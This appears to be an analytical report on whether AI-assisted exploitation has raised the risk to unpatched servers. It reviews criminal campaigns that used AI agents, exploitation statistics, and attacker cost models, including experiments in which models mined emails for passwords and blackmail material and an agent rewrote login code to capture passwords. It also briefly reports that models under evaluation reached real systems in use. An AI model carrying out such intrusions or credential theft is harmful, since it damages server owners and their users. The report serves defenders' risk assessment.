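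Google expects attackers to use language models more efficiently on n-days than on zero-days, because a patch limits the code the model has to examine. If so, most of the extra danger will fall on people who install patches late. In May 2026, Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. The criminal had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw first.

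*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese attacker built an exploit chain, PHP2Shell, with the help of AI. The attacker gained full control of 25 servers and got into a network affiliated with the US government, according to the report. The case is good evidence that a serious attacker found AI useful, but "AI-assisted" could mean that a model discovered the flaws or only that it tidied up some code. We also can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many servers the attacker tried.

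The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a ransomware group that used AI agents to exploit internet-facing systems and steal data, with members approving the agents' steps. The group targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Some may not have been breached, so this number can't be added to the victim counts for the other campaigns.

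Spies have also used AI against servers. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes an operation that used custom malware and stole login details from government machines.

### Old flaws and 657,000 targets

The attacks by a group that Cisco's research unit Talos calls UAT-10147 are more relevant to owners who haven't patched for years. When Talos first described the group in August 2026, it had found affected servers belonging to governments, universities and companies in Brazil, Bolivia, Canada, China and Vietnam. Talos called the group's use of AI "semi-autonomous". AI agents refined exploits, handled errors and automated work inside servers that the group had already broken into.

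Talos then went through 6,360 files on the group's exposed server. The target lists covered 656,857 systems, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, and the group had marked 20,427 of them as especially interesting. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) reports extensive scanning in the logs but much less evidence of successful break-ins or lasting access.

The confirmed successes came from three flaws, according to ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success*:

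| Software | Year of the flaw's CVE | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberPanel (manages web hosting) | 2024 | Ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers |
| PHP on Windows | 2024 | Ran code on 18 servers |
| cPanel (manages web hosting) | 2026 | Reached administrator functions on 19 servers, and ran commands on at least 6 of them |

The makers had fixed all three flaws, and all three are in KEV, CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The group had used AI to modify an already public exploit for cPanel. It also tried flaws in a dozen WordPress add-ons and several other kinds of software, as well as Log4Shell-type attacks and password guessing. These attempts reached far more systems but produced few confirmed successes.

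Altogether, the group gained some kind of access to 61 servers through the three flaws, or about one for every 10,800 systems on its lists. Its actual success rate may have been higher, because it did not necessarily attack every listed system. The CyberPanel result, 24 of 13,028 or 0.18%, is closer to a true success rate.

Even that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 13,028 servers still had the flaw. If 1% did, about 130 servers were vulnerable and the attack worked on 18% of them. If only 0.2% did, about 26 were vulnerable and it worked on nearly all of them. Anyone with a script could have attacked this flaw for more than a year beforehand, so many owners may have already patched, replaced or lost their servers. The success rate across all servers can therefore be low even if the risk is very high for the few that remain unpatched.

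When the group focused on one target, a Vietnamese government map server, it tried one method after another. Talos confirmed that the group downloaded two files containing usernames and other internal details, which it then used to guess passwords. The group also spent ten days trying to break a 512-bit encryption key and failed. Researchers first broke a key of that length in 1999, so access to AI had not given this group expert abilities.

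It is unclear how much of the operation depended on AI. Talos found strong signs that AI helped create 209 files, about 3% of the total, and mixed or inconclusive signs for the rest. Talos used language models to help analyse the files, and Chen warns that the models' judgements about whether AI had written something needed much more human checking than their summaries or timelines did. The 3% figure could therefore be too low or too high. Even if it is accurate, a few AI-written programs could have done a large share of the operation's work.

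### A "marked rise" since September

The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity centre, sees a wider range of incidents than a company studying one attacker's server. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) describes reports from organisations in several sectors. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security tests.

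None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. According to the NCSC, the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and learned from their failures immediately. They were also cheap to run, partly because attackers could use capable open-weight models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold inside the network. Neither Martin nor Faisal says how many attacks there were, how many succeeded or how large the rise was.

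Martin's earlier article, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), noted on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. If both articles are right, the rise came quickly. But the NCSC was also learning to recognise these attacks during the same two months, so some of the rise may reflect better detection.

Martin mentions reports that attackers used one of these agent programs to compromise the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned of its use by criminals and governments. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes how the company and its subsidiary Mandiant responded to recent intrusions that attackers had largely automated with such software. Riley adds that one attacker used agents during an intrusion in the US aerospace industry, and that another spent more than a month scanning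 a wide range of organisations in Asia.

Agents of this kind try many things quickly and leave traces that defenders can notice, but an owner who never looks at the server's logs is unlikely to see them. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

Many AI-run attacks don't depend on a software flaw. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes seven incidents whose common weakness was logins, such as guessable passwords and badly configured sign-on systems. In a campaign in Taiwan, the attackers took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. One of the seven did exploit a 2025 software flaw in a program for building AI workflows, and ended in automated extortion. Tenable sells a product that looks for login weaknesses, so it has an interest in emphasising them, but its findings fit the older evidence from decoy servers with weak passwords.

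### More success or more attempts?

The PaperCut attacker may have succeeded on 44% of servers in one day, while UAT-10147 succeeded on only 0.18% in its attack on CyberPanel. Most of this difference could come from the targets rather than from how well the AI worked. The PaperCut attacker chose servers that appeared to run PaperCut, and attacked a few days after the fix was released, when many owners had not installed it. UAT-10147 tested a flaw from 2024 on a long list of servers, and most of their owners may have fixed it long before.

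ThreatRoundup's headline, that AI "scales attacks, not success", therefore goes beyond the evidence. Supporting it would require comparing the same attacker with and without AI, and no such comparison exists for any of these campaigns. Without AI, UAT-10147 might have broken into fewer than 61 servers, or just as many.

The PaperCut files contain a little evidence that AI can raise the success rate of attacks. The agent studied the failures and changed the code, and one such repair led to completed attacks on eight more servers, a small gain in a campaign with 440 victims. Low-effort mass attacks in the past usually left out this kind of adjustment because it took too much skilled time. Laboratory agents have become much better at similar work, as their results on CVE-Bench show.

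AI also raises the success rate by saving attackers time. An exploit that is ready on day four will work on more unpatched servers than the same exploit on day forty. AI can have this effect without being better than a human expert, as long as it is faster or available to someone who can't hire one. The time saved probably explains more of the damage in the PaperCut campaign than the repairs do, though speed matters little for a server that nobody ever patches.

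The evidence that AI increases the number of attempts is broader. The NCSC describes agents as exhaustive and cheap to run at scale, and both UAT-10147 and the PaperCut attacker managed target lists that would have been tedious to handle by hand. But a large number of attempts doesn't by itself show that an attacker used AI, since WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 without it.

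A small group may now be able to try more different flaws than before. UAT-10147 tried flaws in software including hosting panels, WordPress add-ons, databases and mapping software. If AI made this possible, owners of less common software have lost some of the protection they had when attackers didn't bother with them. But Talos could confidently attribute only a small share of the group's files to AI, and a patient person could have gathered many of the same exploits from public sources.

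The low success rates understate the risk to an unpatched server, because they include all the servers on which the attack could not have worked. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes the rising threat to weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. An old server with several known flaws has weaknesses of this kind, and every additional attempt puts it at more risk.

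The campaigns do not yet show attackers using AI to write exploits for the many old flaws that never had one, which is one of the main fears about old servers. UAT-10147's confirmed break-ins used flaws that were already known to be exploited, and the PaperCut attacker and the system that Google found worked on recent patches. A server that was safe only because nobody had written an exploit for it may still be safe for that reason, although the tests suggest that writing one has become much cheaper.

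### What an exposed server cannot show

Much of the detail in these cases is available because the PaperCut attacker, UAT-10147, the ransomware criminals and the owner of the patch-comparing system failed to protect their own machines. More careful attackers are missing from this evidence, and they may use AI differently. A skilled group might get more out of the same model, choose its targets better and avoid the noise that the NCSC describes. It might also rely on AI less, because it already has people who can write exploits. These cases could therefore make AI look either less or more important than it is.

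AI may affect which attackers get caught this way. An agent that writes notes for its next session leaves a much better record than a person who keeps the plan in their head. If inexperienced people now run campaigns that used to require a skilled team, more attackers may also make basic mistakes with their own servers. Either effect would make AI-run attacks more common among discovered cases than among all attacks.

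Even a complete set of files doesn't fully show what happened in an attack. An attacker's program can log a success that didn't happen. Talos had to separate confirmed events from those that scanning software had only reported, and in many cases found no confirmed result. The files also seldom show what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone noticed the intruder or the attacker sold the access. Blackpoint could not identify the model behind every change to the code or tell which decisions a person had made.

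Some evidence comes from security evaluations rather than from careless criminals. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems that people were using during evaluations in the summer of 2026, although no attacker was directing them. Most of them got in by basic means, including the reuse of exposed login details.

Reports from victims could fill more of the gaps, but they are biased too. The NCSC learns of an attack only if somebody notices and reports it, which larger organisations with security staff are more likely to do than a small firm with one forgotten web server. If a careful attacker breaks into such a server, the only evidence may be on the server itself, which nobody is checking.

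## Do the exploitation statistics show a change?

If AI has made servers much easier to break into, overall statistics should eventually show attackers using more flaws, using them sooner, or getting in through flaws more often than through stolen passwords. The main counts of exploited flaws all rose in 2026, but estimates of the increase range from about 10% to almost 100%, depending on what each organisation counts. Most of these figures also leave out repeated attacks on well-known flaws, which are the attacks an old server is most likely to face.

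### Discovery has grown faster than exploitation

*The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, a Talos newsletter (Rosendahl, 2026), reports more than 70,000 CVEs published in the first nine months of 2026, 105% more than a year earlier. New entries in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws rose by only 37%.

Additions to the catalogue had already risen by 30% in 2025. For every 100 flaws added in 2024, 130 were added in 2025 and 178 in 2026. Another 30% rise would have brought the 2026 figure to 169, so only about nine of the 178 exceed the earlier trend.

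The number of CVEs depends partly on record-keeping. More organisations may now issue CVE identifiers, so more flaws get one, according to Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation. But that change is unlikely to explain the rise within 2026. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, more than double (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). AI-assisted searching is a more plausible cause of such a fast increase.

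*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total then passed 100,000 by mid-November. Going from 70,000 to 100,000 in about seven weeks would require nearly twice August's pace. Either disclosures sped up again in the autumn, or the two totals include different records.

### What a steady 1.4% means

VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a larger list of exploited flaws than CISA does. In the first half of 2026, it found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws. That is 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

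The danger can grow even if attackers exploit a steady percentage of published flaws. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Compared with the previous six months, exploited flaws rose by 10%, but their share fell because published CVEs rose by 45%.

Press coverage in November still put the share of flaws exploited near 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025. But Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's list with CISA's and several others, listed only 674 by the end of August, or about 84 a month. Reaching 1,400 by mid-November would have required about 290 a month from September on. It seems more likely that people were repeating the percentage from the first half of the year than that exploitation more than tripled in the autumn.

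The 1.4% also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw, because Garrity divides all 495 flaws by the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, and many of the 495 became public in earlier years. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because the change in who can issue CVEs affects only one of them.

### Are attackers starting to use older flaws?

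Writing an exploit takes much less work with AI, so attackers might start using old flaws that nobody had bothered to exploit. If they do, the first recorded attack on a flaw should more often come years after the flaw became public.

Rosendahl notes that about a third of this year's KEV entries are for flaws from 2025 or earlier, and takes this as a sign of slow patching. But this counts a flaw published in December and exploited in January as old. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full report behind Garrity's article, gives more detailed ages. The table compares them with VulnCheck's figures for 2025, and its last column adjusts for the different lengths of the two periods.

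| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (12 months) | First half of 2026 (6 months) | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exploited by the day of publication) | 256 | 116 | −9% |
| 1–31 days | 80 | 75 | +88% |
| 32–365 days | 228 | 156 | +37% |
| 1–2 years | 92 | 56 | +22% |
| 2–4 years | 117 | 37 | −37% |
| More than 4 years | 111 | 55 | −1% |
| All | 884 | 495 | +12% |

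Flaws more than four years old were no more likely to be added to the list in early 2026 than in 2025, and those between two and four years old were added less often. VulnCheck had therefore seen no wave of first attacks on long-neglected flaws by June. Similarly, in the campaigns that security companies uncovered, attackers mostly used recently patched flaws or ones that others had already exploited.

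June may have been too early to see such a wave. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only in April and restricted access to it, and no Chinese model came close to its level until the autumn. Attacks on obscure old software are also among the least likely to attract attention.

The largest increase was in flaws that attackers first exploited between one day and one month after publication. VulnCheck found nearly as many of these in six months as in all of 2025. Garrity nevertheless describes early exploitation as steady, at roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. That total also includes flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, which became slightly less common, offsetting part of the increase.

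Timing could explain some of the increase. If a CVE comes out a few days earlier, the same attack moves from the first row of the table to the second. But the first row fell by only 12 flaws per half-year, while the second rose by 35, so timing could explain at most about a third.

Google also found more exploitation of recently published flaws. It counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about 67% in the monthly rate. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure as almost 100%, perhaps because it compares different periods. Google attributes the rise to the rapid use of serious known flaws rather than to "a flood of new zero-days".

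One would expect this pattern if AI were helping attackers turn patches into exploits. Google thinks this is possible, but its counts do not record how attackers wrote their exploits. The counts also exclude old flaws by design, so they mainly describe the danger to owners who patch a few weeks late.

### Do attackers prefer the flaws that AI finds?

AI could also increase exploitation indirectly, by giving attackers more flaws to choose from. A research company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. The flaw became public in February 2026, and according to Greig, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more groups within seven. Nothing in Greig's account suggests that the attackers used AI.

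Google found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*), which should make them more attractive to attackers. Yet Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI and evidence of exploitation for only 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the overall figure of 1.4%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and many of the flaws were so new that attackers might not have used them yet.

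This comparison leaves out most of what AI has found. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. The rest may include duplicates, harmless mistakes and serious flaws awaiting a fix. Garrity concludes that people have exaggerated the effect of AI discovery so far. That is a fair reading of the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show what will happen as more of these flaws become public.

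### How time to exploit became negative

Mandiant measures the time between the fix for a flaw and attackers' first use of it. In *M-Trends 2026*, it estimated a mean of −7 days for 2025, meaning that attackers first used a flaw an average of seven days before the fix (Kutscher, 2026).

Only zero-days can have negative times, and a few long-running ones can pull down the mean. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it. The times add up to 45 − 115 = −70 days, so the mean is −7 days, even though owners had five days to patch nine of the ten flaws. The mean alone doesn't show whether 2025 resembled this example or whether most attacks came before the fix.

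The shorter edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), written for executives, links the fall to zero-days, including some in routers and other equipment at the edge of a network. The number of zero-days grew less than the change in the mean might suggest. *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google recorded 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Google describes this as part of a stable range and acknowledges that its counts may miss undiscovered attacks.

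For a server that nobody has patched in three years, it makes little difference whether attackers first exploited a flaw a week before the fix or two months after it. The mean also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the server's other flaws are likely to be exploited.

Patching can matter even when time to exploit is negative. In July 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a server for sharing company documents, before Microsoft had fixed it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups did so and that three more joined in after the patches came out. An owner who patched immediately could keep out those three.

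### Different clocks

Other organisations publish very different figures for what sounds like the same measure. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security company, measures the time from a CVE's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck measures the time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation it can find.

| Organisation | Starting point | End point | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
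|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the fix | First exploitation | Mean of −7 days (2025) | Mean of 63 days (2018–19) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) | Median of 120 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | Listing by CISA | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 (2025) | Median of 8.5 days, mean of 61 (2024) |

All three figures show attackers moving faster, but each depends heavily on which flaws the organisation includes. VulnCheck's median is long because about 30% of its flaws were more than a year old when it found the first evidence of an attack. Rapid7's times are much shorter, so its data can include few such flaws, since a single four-year-old flaw among 100 would add more than 14 days to the mean.

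A short observation period can also make attacks look faster. Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026), but in VulnCheck's data, at most 39% of exploited flaws were attacked within a month. A count limited to flaws disclosed and exploited in the same quarter would leave out delays longer than about three months. If Rapid7 counted mainly new flaws, both figures could be correct.

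Some people credit Mandiant with an even shorter figure of 10 hours, and others credit Synack, a security-testing company. Kutscher's announcement of Mandiant's results does not contain this figure. It does give the median time one criminal group takes to pass access to another, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The source of the 10-hour figure is unclear, and nobody can compare it with the figures in the table without knowing when the measured period starts and ends and which flaws it covers.

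### How break-ins begin

Counts of flaws say little about how much damage attackers did with them. For that, it helps to look at investigations of real break-ins.

Each year the telecoms company Verizon compiles data on breaches investigated by its own staff, police forces and other security companies. Verizon (2026) reported that 31% of breaches started with the exploitation of a vulnerability, which overtook stolen login details for the first time in the report's 19 years. The share was 20% in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

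The share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw can rise even if the number of such breaches does not. Suppose 20 of 100 breaches began this way one year and 20 did again the next, while all other breaches fell from 80 to 45. The share would rise from 20% to 31%. Verizon's comparison also depends on investigators knowing how the intruder got in, which they often do not when the logs are missing.

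In Mandiant's investigations, the share for 2025 was almost the same, at 32%, but exploits had already been the most common way attackers got in for six years in a row. The two companies see different victims, so a jump in one company's data may not reflect a change across the internet.

Neither report can show the effect of 2026's AI models. Verizon's incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Mandiant's data end in December 2025. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed the rise more on organisations falling behind on patching than on AI, although they expected new models to make matters worse. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be a year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

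### How much of the change is due to AI?

Much of the acceleration happened before AI could write exploits reliably. Mandiant's mean time to exploit had already dropped to five days by 2023. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, and its infographic gives seven for 2022. The steepest part of that rise therefore came before Mythos Preview and the other models that did well in the exploit-writing tests. Attributing all of the 2026 growth to AI would mean assuming that whatever drove the earlier growth had stopped.

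Improved detection accounts for some of the growth. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw on VulnCheck's list. Two companies that protect WordPress sites, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws. Garrity links much of the growth since 2024 to such companies assigning more CVEs to WordPress add-ons. Attackers may have been exploiting similar add-ons for years without anyone recording it in a form that VulnCheck could count.

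The counts still miss many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's decoys, which run real vulnerable software, detected attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA's catalogue included only 12 of those 61. Talos's estimate of 37% growth relies on that catalogue, so it could be too low if AI has mainly helped attackers with less prominent software, or too high if CISA has become quicker to add flaws.

These lists also count each flaw only once, no matter how many servers attackers break into with it, which is an even greater problem for anyone studying old servers. The PaperCut campaign hit at least 440 servers but could add no more than two flaws to the lists. The group UAT-10147 gained access through three flaws that were already in CISA's KEV catalogue. If a hundred similar groups started using AI agents to attack the same three flaws, the number of entries in the catalogue would not change.

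Sensors that record attempted attacks would record a rise in attacks on old flaws. In the first week of September 2026, Shadowserver's decoys were still receiving attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 to 2019 in Citrix and Fortinet network equipment and in a tool for testing PHP programs, according to Zero Day Clock. An unpatched server from those years remains a target, even though attacks on it no longer count as new exploitation. But sensors cannot easily distinguish an AI agent's requests from an old script's, so their data would not show what caused a rise in attempts.

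### The NCSC's two assessments

When Britain's NCSC published its annual report on 3 November 2026, officials cited the surge in discovered flaws as a sign that AI was transforming cybersecurity, but experts had not yet observed "a corresponding rise in exploitation", according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, still warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

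The later assessment is better evidence of what attackers are doing now because it draws on more recent incidents, and it supports Horne's warning more than the catalogue figures do. But the agency may not have reversed its position. Published flaws had doubled, so a "corresponding" rise in exploitation would be very large. AI-assisted attacks could rise markedly from a low base without doubling the total, especially if criminals were using agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

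The weaknesses in the late-November report were already known, so many of the attacks would not have added entries to CISA's catalogue. Similarly, the November annual report found that even hackers linked to governments often got in through internet-facing software whose owner had not installed an available patch. The NCSC has so far described the growing danger to old servers only in words. To measure the increase, it would have to publish how many incidents began with such unpatched software before and after September.

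## How does cheaper exploitation change the cost of not patching?

We cannot yet tell from the statistics how much AI has added to the danger for old servers. But comparing an attacker's costs with their likely income gives a rough idea of which servers should become more attractive targets as exploits get cheaper. An owner can make a similar comparison to decide whether a server is worth patching or replacing.

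### When an attack pays

Most people ignore most security advice, yet few are regularly harmed. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains this by the limits on criminals who want to make money. They can keep going only if their average income per attack is higher than their average cost. That average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. In Herley's view, most assets escape because nobody targets them, not because nobody could break in.

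*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* uses a similar formula that separates out the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit. Combining the two gives a simple test. An attack pays when:

servers reached × chance of success × value per server > cost of the exploit + (servers reached × cost per attempt)

An attacker pays for an exploit once, whether they use it on ten servers or ten thousand. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. This helps explain why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users, even though it is often easier to attack.

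### A rare product with 500 servers

This example uses assumed, round numbers. Suppose 500 servers on the internet run an old product with a known flaw, and nobody has written an exploit for it. An exploit would work on 20% of the servers, because settings on the rest block it. Access to one server is worth $100 to the attacker, and each attempt costs $2.

The attacker would spend $1,000 on attempts, get into 100 servers, and earn $10,000. The attacker loses $21,000 if an expert charges $30,000 to write the exploit, but makes $7,000 if an AI model can write it for $2,000. The $2,000 figure is roughly what Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost in the test by Xiao and colleagues, though those worked only for someone who already had access to the machine. An exploit that works over the internet could cost more or less.

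The result depends heavily on how much a server is worth to the attacker. The table changes only that assumption.

| Value of one server | Total income | Profit with a $30,000 exploit | Profit with a $2,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | −$29,000 | −$1,000 |
| $100 | $10,000 | −$21,000 | $7,000 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | $69,000 | $97,000 |

The cheaper exploit turns a loss into a profit only if a server is worth between $30 and $310 to an attacker. Below that range, the attack loses money at either price. Above it, the attack would have been profitable even with an expert, so the owners were relying on no criminal noticing the opportunity.

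The actual value of a hacked computer varies widely. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand hacked computers, or less than 20 cents each. At that price, the attack would lose money even with a free exploit. But those were mostly personal computers, and the figures are more than a decade old. A company's mail server should be worth much more, especially to a ransomware gang.

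Cheap exploits also lower the number of servers needed to make an attack worthwhile. An attacker who earns $100 per server would need to compromise about 1,700 servers to recover the cost of the expert's exploit, but only about 110 to recover the cost of the AI model's. A product can therefore become a target even if its number of users and their security stay the same.

A profitable attack may still never happen. Criminals have limited time, and a group that could run something like the PaperCut campaign might not bother with a $7,000 job. Criminals also compete, so several groups might have to share the same 500 servers. And if AI makes break-ins much more common, access to each server may sell for less.

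The formula doesn't fit spies, who may want one organisation's secrets at almost any price. They could often already afford experts, so cheaper exploits should change their choice of targets less than criminals'.

### How many targets can get individual attention?

When an attacker has a long list of targets, the cost of each attempt matters as much as the cost of the exploit. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones. Doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, but doubles the cost of a targeted attack, because somebody has to work on each victim.

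One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800, which would have paid a minimum-wage worker to spend an hour on each of 386 people. To match the spammer's income, the worker would have needed to earn about 900,000 times as much per target. Personal attention helps, but by far less than that. In one experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for a personalised phishing email, compared with 16% for a generic one.

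Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are worth far more than average and whom they can identify in advance. Few people qualify, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. A small firm with an old web server was probably safer for the same reason.

AI agents make it much cheaper to work on each target individually, but the total cost still grows with the number of targets. When the group UAT-10147 attacked the hosting software CyberPanel, it got into 24 of 13,028 servers. If it had spent $1 on an AI agent for every server, each successful break-in would have cost about $540. An ordinary script makes more sense for a list like that. The PaperCut attacker used ordinary software for the mass attack and AI to work on the failures.

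Attackers can also save money by skipping targets where the attack can't work or wouldn't be profitable. Herley shows how difficult this can be. If only one target in 10,000 is profitable, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, they need a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Old servers are easier to sort than people, because it is often possible to see what software they run. It is harder to tell from outside whether the owner could pay a ransom, but an agent that gets in can read the files to find out.

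Agents might also succeed more often by trying many different approaches on one server. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) examines this possibility mathematically. A script that fails against a server once will usually fail again. But suppose an agent makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of getting past any one defence. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 88% against a single defence, 18% against two and 2% against three. Lohn concludes that a few more defences can make up for an enormous increase in the number of attacks.

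The calculation is less reassuring for a neglected server because, as Lohn notes, a web service open to the internet may have few defences in front of the flaw. Attackers that learn from their failures are also more dangerous than the calculation suggests, because they can defeat one defence, then move on to the next. Against them, the defences Lohn describes help mainly by giving somebody time to notice the attack, so they offer much less protection on a server that nobody watches.

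### Making more money from each break-in

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* argues that language models could make exploits cheaper and each break-in more profitable. Ransomware attacks use the same approach on every victim, but attackers could use a model to work out what each victim would pay most to protect.

The researchers tested this on half a million emails from Enron, a collapsed US energy company. A standard tool for finding sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% false alarms. The standard tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100.

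A stronger model also worked out from the emails that one employee was having an affair, which a blackmailer could have used. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars at 2025 prices, but these prices fall quickly. GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. An old Exchange server may hold years of similar email.

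In another test, the researchers gave an agent control of five web servers, each running different software. The agent changed the login code on all five to capture users' passwords, though it could not restart one of the servers to put the change into effect. A competent programmer could have done the same by hand, but a single script that worked on many websites would have been hard to write because websites differ so much.

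If methods like these raised the value of a server in the worked example from $100 to $400, even the $30,000 exploit would make a $9,000 profit. A rise in a server's value could therefore put it at risk, just as a fall in the price of exploits could. The experiments used old data and test machines, so they do not show how much more criminals would earn in practice. Criminals would also need buyers for the stolen information, and Herley gives several examples of access that turned out to be hard to sell.

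### What the owner stands to lose

A break-in can cost the owner far more than it earns the attacker. An attacker may sell access to a server for $100 and leave its owner with weeks of lost work. So a server can need protection even if criminals would make little from it.

The owner's expected yearly loss from leaving a server alone is the chance of a break-in that year multiplied by the loss it would cause. Patching or replacing the server makes sense if it would reduce that expected loss by more than it costs, including the risk that the work itself causes problems.

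Suppose the owner of one of the 500 servers would lose $50,000 in a break-in and could avoid the risk by paying $3,000 a year for a replacement. Suppose also that, while exploits were expensive, there was a 1% chance each year that somebody would attack the product. Since the attack works on 20% of the servers, the yearly chance of a break-in was 0.2%. The expected loss was therefore $100 a year, far less than the price of a replacement, so keeping the old server was reasonable.

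If cheaper exploits raise the chance of an attack to 50%, the yearly chance of a break-in rises to 10% and the expected loss to $5,000. With these figures, replacing the server saves money on average whenever the chance of an attack is above 30%.

Nobody can estimate that chance well for a rare product, so an owner should not trust the result too much. The expected loss is also only an average, and a firm that could not survive a $50,000 loss has good reason to pay for protection even if it costs more than the expected loss.

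### How long should an owner wait before patching?

Patches can break working systems, so installing one immediately is not always the cheapest choice. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, argue that owners who wait may be acting rationally. The danger from attackers rises in the weeks after a patch comes out. Meanwhile the danger from the patch falls, because other people install it and report any problems. By this reasoning, an owner should install the patch as soon as:

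(chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in

Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of causing a failure, installing it costs almost nothing, and a break-in would cost ten times as much as the failure. The owner should then patch once the chance of a break-in from waiting exceeds 0.5%.

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to find out how often patches went wrong. Software makers had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. In half of those 20 cases, the problem became public within 17.5 days, though one took 500 days. For owners who can't estimate their chance of a break-in, the researchers suggest waiting either 10 or 30 days, because fewer new problems appeared after those points. They acknowledge in a footnote that this advice would work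 much less well if everybody followed it, since nobody would be left to discover the bad patches.

The 18% figure probably exaggerates the risk to any single owner. One Microsoft patch counted as bad for six months, although it was harmless for the first four and then conflicted with a later update. The figure also comes from patches that are about 25 years old, and software makers may test patches better or worse today.

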